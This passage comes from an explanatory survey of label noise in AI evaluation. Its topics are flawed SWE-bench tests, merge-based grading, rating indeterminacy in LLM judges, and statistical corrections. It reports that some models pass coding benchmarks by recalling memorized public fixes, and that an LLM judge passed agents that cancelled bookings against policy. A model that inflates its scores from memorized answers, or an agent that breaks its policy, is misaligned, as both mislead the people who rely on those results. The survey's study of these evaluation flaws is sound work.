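The true share could be higher, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 problems. Narrow tests are probably rarer among these, since o3 passed them reliably, though it may have passed some because it had memorized the original fix. Auditing only failures also misses tests that are too lenient. Even 16.4% is well above the estimate of 5% to 10%, and Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

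All 82 problems had passed a screening in which one objection was enough to remove a problem, so all three developers must have missed the flaw or thought it minor. Narrow tests are probably easy to overlook because an annotator who has just read the developer's fix has to imagine a different fix that would also work. The annotators in EfficientQA similarly had to think of a second meaning before they could call a question ambiguous.

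### Passing a test from memory

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Models can score higher because the original fixes are public and many models were trained on them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. If these are among the 82, a model that solved them and the 418 sound problems would score 89.8%.

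One of the 31 problems seems to come from Django, a system for building websites. Its tests fail without a setting named `edit_only`, which isn't an explicit requirement in the description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a setting with that name in about version 4.1, and decided to add it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

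The label "correct" is accurate in these cases, because the memorized fix does work. But a narrow test favors models that have memorized the developer's fix over models that produce their own. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had similar flaws

SWE-Bench Pro contains longer problems, but a program collected them from project histories in much the same way. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of these problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged problem before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view.

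The agents and researcher judged 200 problems broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Their judgements about the type of flaw overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents and researcher in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

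Models can pass some broken problems. By the engineers' count, 24.7% of the benchmark's problems had a main flaw other than lenient tests. If all of those were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, but one model had already scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing a conventional function name or remembering the fix. OpenAI had found that models memorised some material from SWE-Bench Pro, though less than from its predecessor.

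Counting broken problems doesn't show how many fixes get the wrong label, so the coding-data company Datacurve tried to measure this directly in May 2026. It picked 30 problems at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each problem three times, and an LLM judge decided whether each fix really worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the results:

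| Benchmark | Correct fixes that the tests rejected | Wrong fixes that the tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The 24% figure is consistent with OpenAI's findings, but Datacurve was comparing a rival benchmark with its own, and an LLM judge can make mistakes. The 900 attempts on each benchmark cover only 30 problems, so a few problems with bad tests could account for most of the rejected fixes. Such errors can change the ranking of models, as a later section explains.

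Some tests even require the wrong behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a problem from the software project flipt, in which a bug originally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test passes only if it returns "false". The developers later corrected the operator, but the benchmark still uses the old tests, so a correct fix fails.

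DeepSWE avoids old tests. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 problems from scratch, with a checking program for each. These programs accept any fix that behaves correctly, whatever names it uses, and Datacurve keeps the reference fixes only so reviewers can inspect them. For existing benchmarks, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Publishing the hidden requirements would be especially useful because readers could see which failures were due to a missing function name.

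### Merge decisions as labels

Good tests can establish that a fix works, but not that it is readable or suits the rest of the project. Maintainers consider all of this when they decide whether to merge a change. That decision is also a binary label, and the research group METR used it to check the labels from SWE-bench Verified. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. The main analysis covered only patches that had passed the tests.

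The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, much as Bryant and Ng divided a grammar corrector's score by the human average. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the 68% figure is about 54% to 80%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, but any score from 43% to 63% would fit the data. Still, noise clearly doesn't explain all of the maintainers' refusals, because their raw acceptance rate for AI patches that passed the tests was only a third to a half.

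The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and sometimes for not fixing the problem at all. On average, they considered the human patches 90% of the way to an acceptable change, so they probably rejected many of those patches over details. The AI models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could have revised a patch after the maintainer's comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

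METR found little sign of narrow tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is weaker evidence against OpenAI's audit than it seems, because the sample was small and not random, and the maintainers applied a stricter criterion than OpenAI's engineers. A working patch with untidy code could fail both a narrow test and the maintainer's review, so METR wouldn't have counted it as a wrongly rejected fix.

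*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) turns reviewers' demands into tests instead of asking maintainers again. Each of its 303 problems has one set of tests for whether the fix works and another for requirements taken from real review comments. Four language models produced 644 fixes that worked, but 221 of these (34%) violated a requirement. The tests make the labels repeatable, though each requirement may reflect what one reviewer happened to ask for.

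### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, also tests whether a maintainer would merge a change, but maintainers write down their criteria in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per problem. Some criteria are "blockers", which means the maintainer would refuse a solution that fails any of them, and such a solution scores zero. Any other solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

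In one problem, the model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user would see exactly the same text, so this solution would pass a test of behaviour. It fails the maintainer's criteria because, if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination.

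The creators took several precautions against rejecting valid solutions. Each problem's author must write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. For complex problems, a language model adapts the tests to the solution's names and structure. This should prevent failures like the one in Pylint, though the model could also remove a legitimate check. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as fewer false positives (wrong solutions accepted) and in another as fewer errors of both kinds.

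Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but has larger problems and 43% more blockers. The top score at launch was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Adding blockers can catch more bad solutions, but it also increases the chance of rejecting a good one.

The new version also puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers requirements that a model should infer. For example, if the description reports a fault in one part of the code and a similar part has the same fault, the model should fix both. This comes close to what OpenAI called a wide test. OpenAI's later definition of the flaw covers only requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer, so whether a requirement counts as thoroughness or as a flaw depends on what a good developer would infer. Most developers would probably agree that a repeated fault needs fixing everywhere and that nobody could have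 guessed the two extra issues in SymPy, but two maintainers could easily disagree about cases in between.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses a similar system of blockers for 100 problems written by working engineers. Nearly half the problems include alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grading program must classify correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, about 22 points higher than on FrontierCode 2.0. Both benchmarks are meant to capture what a maintainer would refuse, but their problems and scoring rules differ, so neither score estimates how often maintainers in general would accept the model's work.

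### Do maintainers agree with each other?

There is little evidence on how consistently maintainers judge patches. METR's finding that maintainers accepted 68% of merged patches is the closest, since it compares a new decision with the project's original one. But the projects had originally accepted every patch in that comparison. Without patches they had refused, it is impossible to calculate a kappa or to tell whether the new reviewers were inconsistent or just stricter. The new reviewers also worked without the usual automatic checks, and a project's standards may have changed since the original decision.

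METR had two maintainers from scikit-learn but divided the patches between them, so their decisions can't be compared directly. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each. After the adjustment for human patches, the average gap between test scores and merge decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The larger gap for pytest could mean that its maintainer was unusually strict about AI patches or that the models wrote worse code for that project, and one reviewer's decisions are not enough to tell which.

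In FrontierCode, an experienced lead and a Cognition researcher review each maintainer's criteria, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project, working alone, would choose the same blockers. In 80% of the problems in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding special cases that the original changes missed. In one original change, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

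## Validating AI judges when more than one rating is reasonable

Before relying on an LLM judge, researchers usually collect several human ratings for each of a few hundred outputs and take the majority vote as the gold label. They then have several candidate judges rate the same outputs and pick the one that matches the gold labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 studies that used this simple rate of agreement. Other studies used kappa or alpha, which also compare single labels.

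This check assumes that every output has one correct rating, so each mismatch counts against the judge. The assumption fails for items like "A cigarette", the definition from SHROOM on which five annotators split three to two. The organisers considered both answers reasonable, but a judge that agrees with the minority loses a point. Guerdan and colleagues call it rating indeterminacy when an item has more than one reasonable rating. A related workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces it to missing context and vague criteria, two of the causes of disagreement described in the first section.

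AI judges can also disagree with human annotators because the judges apply a different criterion, as described in the section on question answering. With rating indeterminacy, however, judges and annotators can apply the same criterion equally well and still give different labels.

### Forced choice and response sets

In a forced-choice task, a rater must pick exactly one option. A rater's response set is all the options the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can contain only "yes", only "no", or both.

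Suppose 20 annotators read the summary of the dentist's message that leaves out the insurance card, and answer "Is this summary correct?" Nobody has told them whether omissions count, so half of them think either answer is reasonable. Suppose we divide them into two groups with the same mix of views. Those who find both answers reasonable say "yes" in group A, to give the summary the benefit of the doubt, and "no" in group B, to be on the safe side.

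| | Only "yes" reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Both reasonable | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 yes, 2 no |
| Group B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 yes, 7 no |

The two groups' majority votes are opposite, so the groups seem to disagree sharply about the summary. If each person had listed every answer they found reasonable, both groups would have produced the same result, with eight people accepting "yes" and seven accepting "no".

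Guerdan and colleagues describe the path from people's views to their forced answers with a formula:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of people who would hold each response set if they worked carefully. E describes their mistakes, such as overlooking a reason to say "no". F gives the probability of each forced answer for each response set, and O gives the resulting share of each forced answer.

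In the example, θ is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) for both groups, in the order of the table. If no rater makes a mistake, E changes nothing, so the share of "yes" answers is 0.3 plus whatever part of the undecided 0.5 F assigns to "yes". F assigns all of it in group A, which gives 0.8, and none of it in group B, which leaves 0.3.

Suppose one in ten of the people who would accept both answers doesn't notice that the card is missing, and so accepts only "yes". Eθ becomes (0.35, 0.2, 0.45). Group A still says "yes" 80% of the time, because those people would have said "yes" anyway, but the share of group B that says "yes" rises to 35%. The same mistake can change one group's answers without changing the other's.

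The formula assumes that everyone who rates an item has the same probability of making a mistake and the same probabilities of choosing each rating when more than one is reasonable. Real annotators probably differ, since some are habitually stricter than others, but the main point doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Why more votes don't help

When annotators must choose one answer, an 80–20 vote for "yes" can come from very different views. Perhaps 80% of people accept only "yes" and 20% accept only "no". Or perhaps 20% accept only "no" and everyone else finds both answers reasonable but leans towards "yes". Collecting more votes would not distinguish the two cases.

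Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even when raters make no mistakes, their response sets can be recovered from forced answers only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each rater finds exactly one option reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the vote gives one number, the share of "yes" answers, but the response sets involve two unknowns, because the shares of raters who find only "yes," only "no," or both reasonable must add up to one.

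The soft labels discussed earlier are therefore only a partial solution, because they still record forced answers.

An example from Guerdan and colleagues shows how comparing soft labels can favour the wrong judge. Because a judge's answers vary, its percentages come from asking it the same question many times. People who find both options reasonable answer "no", while both judges answer "yes" when they find both reasonable.

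| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Forced "yes" | Accepts "yes" | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge X | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Judge Y | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

When forced to pick one answer, Judge X gives exactly the same answers as people, so it scores best in any comparison based on those answers. But it accepts "no" as reasonable every time, while only 60% of people do. Judge Y accepts the same sets of answers as people, and scores lower only because it picks differently when it accepts both answers and must choose one.

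### How much worse the chosen judge can be

To find out when this matters, Guerdan and colleagues first ran a simulation with 50 artificial judges and 100 items, in which they knew everyone's response sets. All the common measures of agreement picked similarly good judges when the task was fully specified, and also when people and judges broke ties in the same direction. When people and judges broke ties in opposite directions, the measures based on majority votes often picked poor judges.

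Random slips by the human raters did less damage. With squared error, the measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, the algebra shows why. Let h be the shares of people who accept each option, and x and y the corresponding shares for two judges. The difference between the judges' errors is

|h − x|² − |h − y|² = |x|² − |y|² + 2h · (y − x)

The human ratings appear only in the last term. Errors that shift h in random directions tend to cancel out over many items, so they barely change the comparison between the judges.

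But slips aren't always random. If annotators mostly err by missing problems, as the first section suggested, h is too low for "inconsistent" throughout, and the formula favours whichever judge also flags fewer problems. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that such slips can reverse a ranking.

They then tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets. One task was about toxic online comments, three were about inferences from short texts, five were about the quality or accuracy of summaries, and two were about replies in a conversation. The inference datasets had 100 human ratings per item, and the summary datasets had three or eight. The researchers used 200 items from each task and asked the models both kinds of question, once to select the one best option and once to select all options that could reasonably apply.

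They scored the judges on two practical tasks. One was to make the same decision as people about each item, such as whether to block a comment. The other was to estimate how common a property is, such as the share of summaries with factual errors. In both tasks, an item counts as toxic or inaccurate if the share of raters whose response sets include that option reaches a threshold, τ.

The judge chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. A gap that large was not typical, but reversals in the ranking were common across the tasks. In notes published with the code, Guerdan and colleagues give an example in which the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

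An important limitation is that the datasets contained only forced answers from people, so the researchers had to reconstruct the human response sets using a parameter, β, the probability that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose three of ten people say a summary contains an error and seven say it doesn't. With β = 0.3, an expected 2.1 of the seven would also have accepted "error", which brings the total to 5.1 out of ten. This is above the threshold of τ = 0.5, so the summary counts as inaccurate. With β = 0, only three in ten accept "error", so the summary counts as accurate. The size of the advantage therefore depends on an assumption about which answers people would have accepted.

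The test also favours response sets because the researchers used them to define good performance. If a company wants to predict how most people would answer a yes-or-no question, the judge with the best forced-choice agreement may be the right one.

The evidence about the judges is firmer because the models did answer both kinds of question. Guerdan and colleagues found that the models differed in how they chose between reasonable options, and that the same model could behave differently from task to task. At least some of the judges must therefore break ties differently from people.

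### Better questions and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to specify the task more fully. If the instructions require a summary to mention everything the patient has to bring, nearly everyone should reject the one that omits the insurance card. This needs no extra ratings and may reduce the number needed. In the simulation, judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified task did as well as those chosen with three per item on an underspecified one. But some criteria, such as helpfulness, will stay vague however long the instructions are.

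When the criterion leaves room for two answers, the question can include a "maybe" option that means "both answers are reasonable". Each of the three response sets then has its own answer, and raters don't have to choose between two answers they find reasonable. The option needs a clear definition because people may also choose "maybe" when they are tired or don't know the facts, as some annotators seem to have done with "possibly correct" in EfficientQA. The label would then mix doubt about the question with doubt about the answer. Evaluators also have to keep "maybe" separate from the other answers when they process the data. In the toxicity data that Guerdan and colleagues used, "not toxic" and "hard to say" had been merged into one category, so the doubtful cases could no longer be identified.

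Another remedy is to let raters select every reasonable option, then use squared error to compare the share of raters who selected each option with the judge's share. This takes no more judge calls than a forced choice, though the effort for raters probably depends on the number of options. Guerdan and colleagues did not measure that effort, but they suggest that selecting both "yes" and "no" may be easier than agonising over one of them, while a long list takes more work because raters have to consider each option.

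The number of possible response sets also grows quickly, from three for a yes-or-no question to 31 for a five-point scale (2^k − 1 for k options). Eight ratings per item are far too few to estimate 31 shares, so the researchers reduced the five-point scales in one summary collection to two labels. Several raters per item are needed however many options there are, because every method in the simulation chose judges poorly with only one to three.

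A team that already has forced answers can ask people for both a forced answer and a response set on a small sample, then use the results to estimate the missing response sets. The notes with the code suggest about 100 such pairs, and one experiment used 200. This method requires few new ratings, but it applies the same conversion to every item. With β = 0.3, it would estimate that 30% of people were willing to reject a summary even if nobody rejected it when forced to choose. This does no harm at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.25 every summary in the collection would count as faulty.

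Teams that can't collect new ratings can repeat the comparison with several values of β and check whether the same judge ranks first each time. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's answers with people's soft labels using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This is less reliable than using response sets, but it doesn't reduce each item to a majority vote.

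With response sets, the evaluator must also choose a threshold. A forum for children might hide a comment if a fifth of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, while a political forum might require more than half. With forced choice, part of this decision depends on how each annotator happens to break ties. As with VeriGray's label for ambiguous sentences, the instructions also need to specify how plausible a second reading must be to count.

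### Preferences between two good answers

Developers often train and compare language models by asking people which of two answers is better. When both answers are good, a forced choice makes people break a tie that they could record with the response set {A, B}.

Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg. One answer is two sentences long, and the other gives ten numbered steps. Both are correct. These are four groups that might compare them:

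| Group | Only the long answer | Either | Only the short answer | Choice when either is fine | Forced votes for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | Coin toss | 55% |
| Readers 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | Long | 90% |
| LLM judge | 20% | 70% | 10% | Short | 20% |
| Readers 3 | 55% | 0% | 45% | Does not arise | 55% |

The first two groups of readers and the judge have the same views, but the long answer's share of their votes ranges from 20% to 90%. In the second group, a weak habit of choosing longer answers looks like an overwhelming preference. Training a model on those votes would probably teach it to write long answers, even though most of the readers didn't care.

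Readers 1 and Readers 3 cast the same share of votes for the long answer, but for different reasons. Most of Readers 1 would be content with either answer. Readers 3 all have a definite preference, so either answer would disappoint nearly half of them. Adding "tie" as a third label would separate the groups, since most of Readers 1 would choose it and none of Readers 3 would.

How often real disagreements resemble each case depends on why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues developed the taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences* by examining 100 random examples of split preferences from each of two datasets. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more examples from each dataset to check how well the categories worked.

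Many of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found look like real differences in what people want. Earlier research had shown that annotators on average favour longer answers, but individuals often disagree about how much detail is right. They also disagree about how an answer should be organised and whether it suits a beginner or an expert. Some requests are matters of taste. In such cases, a tie label describes only the annotators who have no preference. Handling the others' disagreement requires a record of how the group divided, or a clearer request that says who the answer is for.

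Refusals are another common cause of disagreement. Annotators disagree about whether a model should have declined a request, either for safety reasons or because it lacked the ability. They also disagree when both answers are refusals, presumably when, for example, one is curt and the other offers an alternative. An annotator who thinks the model should have answered has no good option, and "tie" would wrongly suggest that both refusals were acceptable. A "both bad" option would distinguish this case from a tie between two good answers.

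### Ties in the judges' own ratings

LLM judges can produce ties even when the evaluator doesn't offer them, because they often rate each answer separately and two answers can get the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one marked as better, and had 12 models rate each response ten times, on its own and without a reference answer. They compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences, so the results show agreement with another model, not with people.

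The columns below show how often the response GPT-4 preferred got a higher, equal or lower rating than the other response. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates with and without ties counted as correct.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
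| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the five-point scale, Llama's agreement with GPT-4 was 50.1% if ties count as wrong, 92.6% if they count as right, and about 71% if a coin toss breaks them. A report that gave only one of these figures could make the judge look useless or excellent, depending on which it chose.

A finer scale reduces ties, but the extra decisions aren't necessarily good ones. Switching Llama to the ten-point scale cut its share of ties by 15 percentage points. About 11 of those points went to agreement with GPT-4 and four to disagreement, so the ties had concealed some useful information. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, but these were split almost evenly between agreement and disagreement, so its extra decisions were little better than chance.

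Girrbach and colleagues treat ties as a weakness, which makes sense if the aim is to pick the best of several answers. To avoid ties, they propose averaging all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single rating it writes. For example, a model that gives a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 9 produces a score of 8.4. Scores based on such probabilities picked the preferred answer at least as accurately as ordinary ten-point ratings, and raised average accuracy by up to five points.

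However, the benchmarks for this test excluded pairs that people had marked as ties, so they can't show whether a judge's scores of 8.4 and 8.3 for two answers reflect a real difference in quality. To find out, researchers would need to check that the judge gives close scores to pairs that people consider equally good.

### Three questions about each customer

Evaluators can also try to reduce disagreement by splitting a broad question into narrower ones. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, did this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In tau2-bench, a benchmark for such agents, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change data, but it must follow a written policy. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a booking that can't be cancelled under the policy, the agent should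 refuse.

Im and a product manager from the same organisation independently labelled 120 of these conversations, or episodes, answering three yes-or-no questions about each. They could see the policy, the whole conversation and every change to the data, but not the verdicts of any automatic evaluator. The last column is calculated from the agreement rates.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Disputed episodes |
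|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 | 19 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 74.2% | 0.31 | 31 |
| Was it right to change the data, or to leave them alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 | 30 |

The two annotators disagreed on at least one of the three questions in 62 of the 120 episodes. Im deliberately included episodes on which the automatic evaluators had disagreed, so that rate doesn't apply to customer-service agents in general. Asking three questions also gave the annotators more chances to disagree. If disagreements on the three questions were independent, agreement rates like these would produce a dispute in about 64 episodes. Some of the disputes may not have affected the overall verdict, since two people can judge an episode a failure for different reasons.

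The 62 disputes remained after the annotators had clarified one of the questions. At first they agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. They then met and decided that an agent complies if the final state of the data complies, even if the agent made a mistake earlier and corrected it. Before that, both "yes" and "no" were reasonable ratings for an agent that had corrected itself, so this was a clear case of rating indeterminacy.

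When they labelled the episodes again, agreement rose by nine points, but kappa stayed at 0.31. Both answered "yes" more often this time, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63%. The new rule must have settled some cases, but the annotators still differed on about a quarter of the episodes. They resolved these disagreements in a meeting and wrote down a reason for each decision. Because they had answered only "yes" or "no", the original labels don't show whether a disagreement came from an oversight or from two reasonable readings of the policy.

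The policy question was also of little use for comparing evaluators. Im tested an LLM judge, the same judge with the policy document, the benchmark's own scoring, and a simple program that checks only whether data changed when it should have. After adjusting for how Im had selected the episodes, the four evaluators agreed with the final human labels on policy compliance 60% to 67% of the time, with no significant differences between them. A rule that called every episode compliant would have agreed 69% of the time. The benchmark's own scoring agreed with people 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, while the LLM judge agreed only 58% of the time.

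Almost all the judge's errors on that question went in the same direction. In an estimated 40% of all episodes, it passed an agent that people had failed, and it did the reverse in only 2%. This could happen if the judge tended to pass agents in borderline cases and people tended to fail them.

But tie-breaking is an unlikely explanation for the most serious cases. In 11 episodes, people's final verdict was that the agent had changed data it should have left alone, for example by cancelling a booking against the policy. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. The strongest model that Im tried as a judge passed six without the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes that people considered correct.

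Asking the judge for a response set, meaning every verdict it considers reasonable, would help separate leniency from error. If the judge had merely given an agent the benefit of the doubt, it should list both "pass" and "fail". If it listed only "pass" for a forbidden cancellation, a different tie-breaking rule wouldn't fix the mistake. Im's judges could return only one of the two verdicts.

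## What label noise does to scores and comparisons

Label noise is the difference between the labels an evaluation uses and the labels someone would give by carefully applying its criterion. It can come from an answer key that omits correct answers, a test that accepts only one function name, or an annotator who overlooks a wrong date. Whatever the source, two error rates are enough to calculate its effect on a score.

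### From true accuracy to observed score

Let a be a system's true accuracy, r the share of its valid outputs that the labels reject, and s the share of its invalid outputs that the labels accept. On average,

observed score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

The first term covers valid outputs that pass, and the second covers invalid outputs that pass by mistake. Suppose r and s are both 10%. A system with a true accuracy of 95% then scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. A system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and a perfect system scores 90%.

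Noise can also raise a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a system's true accuracy a equals s/(r + s), where r is the share of valid outputs the judge rejects and s is the share of invalid outputs it accepts. A judge that rejects 10% of valid outputs and accepts 30% of invalid ones therefore overrates every system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates every system above it, so its error can change direction as a system improves.

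If s is zero and labels reject valid outputs only because references are missing, the formula gives the low coverage bias found in grammar correction. A larger test set doesn't reduce this bias.

### Why comparisons need more outputs

When r and s are the same for two systems, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − s. In the example, five points shrink to four. The scores also vary more from sample to sample, because they are closer to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, a team needs about

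n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs from each system. With perfect labels, the scores are 95% and 90%, and n is about 430. With the noisy labels, they are 86% and 82%, and n is about 1,310. The smaller gap multiplies the requirement by 1.6 and the extra variation nearly doubles it again.

This calculation assumes that each system is tested on its own random sample of inputs. Testing both systems on the same inputs usually requires fewer of them, because neither system can get a harder sample than the other.

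Many benchmarks are too small to separate the best systems even if every label is right. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and Thomadsen (2026) considered only the chance involved in which problems a test contains, and 13 of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified still shared the leading tier. The top-ranked model's score usually partly reflects luck, so they lowered it by between 0.09 and 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. Flawed tests like those in OpenAI's audit add error that this adjustment doesn't cover.

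### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for a gives a correction:

a = (observed score − s) / (1 − r − s)

For the first system, the formula gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 95%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To find r and s, a team has people carefully label a sample of outputs, called a calibration set, and compares their labels with the noisy ones.

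Small errors in r and s matter a great deal. If the team estimates r at 15% instead of 10%, the corrected accuracy comes out at 101%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the calibration set has 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs, and there are enough noisy labels to make their own sampling error negligible, the corrected 95% has a margin of about seven points either way. That is more than the distance to the 90% system. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from r, because nearly all of the system's outputs are valid. Reducing the margin to two points would require about 1,200 valid outputs in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten outputs of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

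The correction also magnifies errors as the labels get worse, because it divides by 1 − r − s. When r + s = 1, the labels accept valid and invalid outputs equally often, so they contain no information about accuracy and the formula divides by zero.

The correction also needs a true label for each output. Lee and colleagues assume that people either don't disagree or have a rule for settling disagreements. For SHROOM's definition "A cigarette", nobody can say whether a label is an error until someone decides which reading of the word counts.

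### When the worse system scores higher

If annotators reject valid outputs and accept invalid ones at the same rates for both systems, and the two rates add up to less than one, noise narrows the expected gap between the systems' scores but doesn't reverse their order. Error rates that differ between systems can reverse it. Suppose annotators never accept an invalid output. A system with 90% true accuracy that has 20% of its valid outputs rejected scores 72%, while a system with 85% true accuracy that has 5% rejected scores about 81%. The worse system then appears to be about nine points better.

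Even a much smaller difference would put the first system behind. If 5% of the second system's valid outputs are still rejected, this happens once more than 10.3% of the first system's are. Differences of this size are plausible, because a grammar corrector that rewrites freely matches fewer references than a cautious one, and a model that has memorized a developer's fix is more likely to pass a narrow test.

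LLM judges can cause such reversals too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its quality, measured by 1 − r − s, was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

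| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same r and s for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate r and s for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse. This correction only divides the gap by 1 − r − s, so it can't change which model is ahead. Here it divided −12.7 by 0.38, which widened the gap to about −33. Using separate rates removed the wrong result that looked certain, but dividing by a number as small as 0.09 left an interval too wide to be useful.

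PPI++ starts from human labels for a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's scores to refine the estimate. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. It ranked the right model first here but overestimated its lead.

A second pair of results, on mathematics questions, is more worrying in one respect, because it shows that a team can check whether a judge treats two systems alike, find no clear difference, and still get the comparison wrong. The judge's quality was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but Gemma was behind by 4.6 points on the raw scores and by 8.9 points after the shared correction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system, which requires some of the labour that an automatic judge was meant to save.

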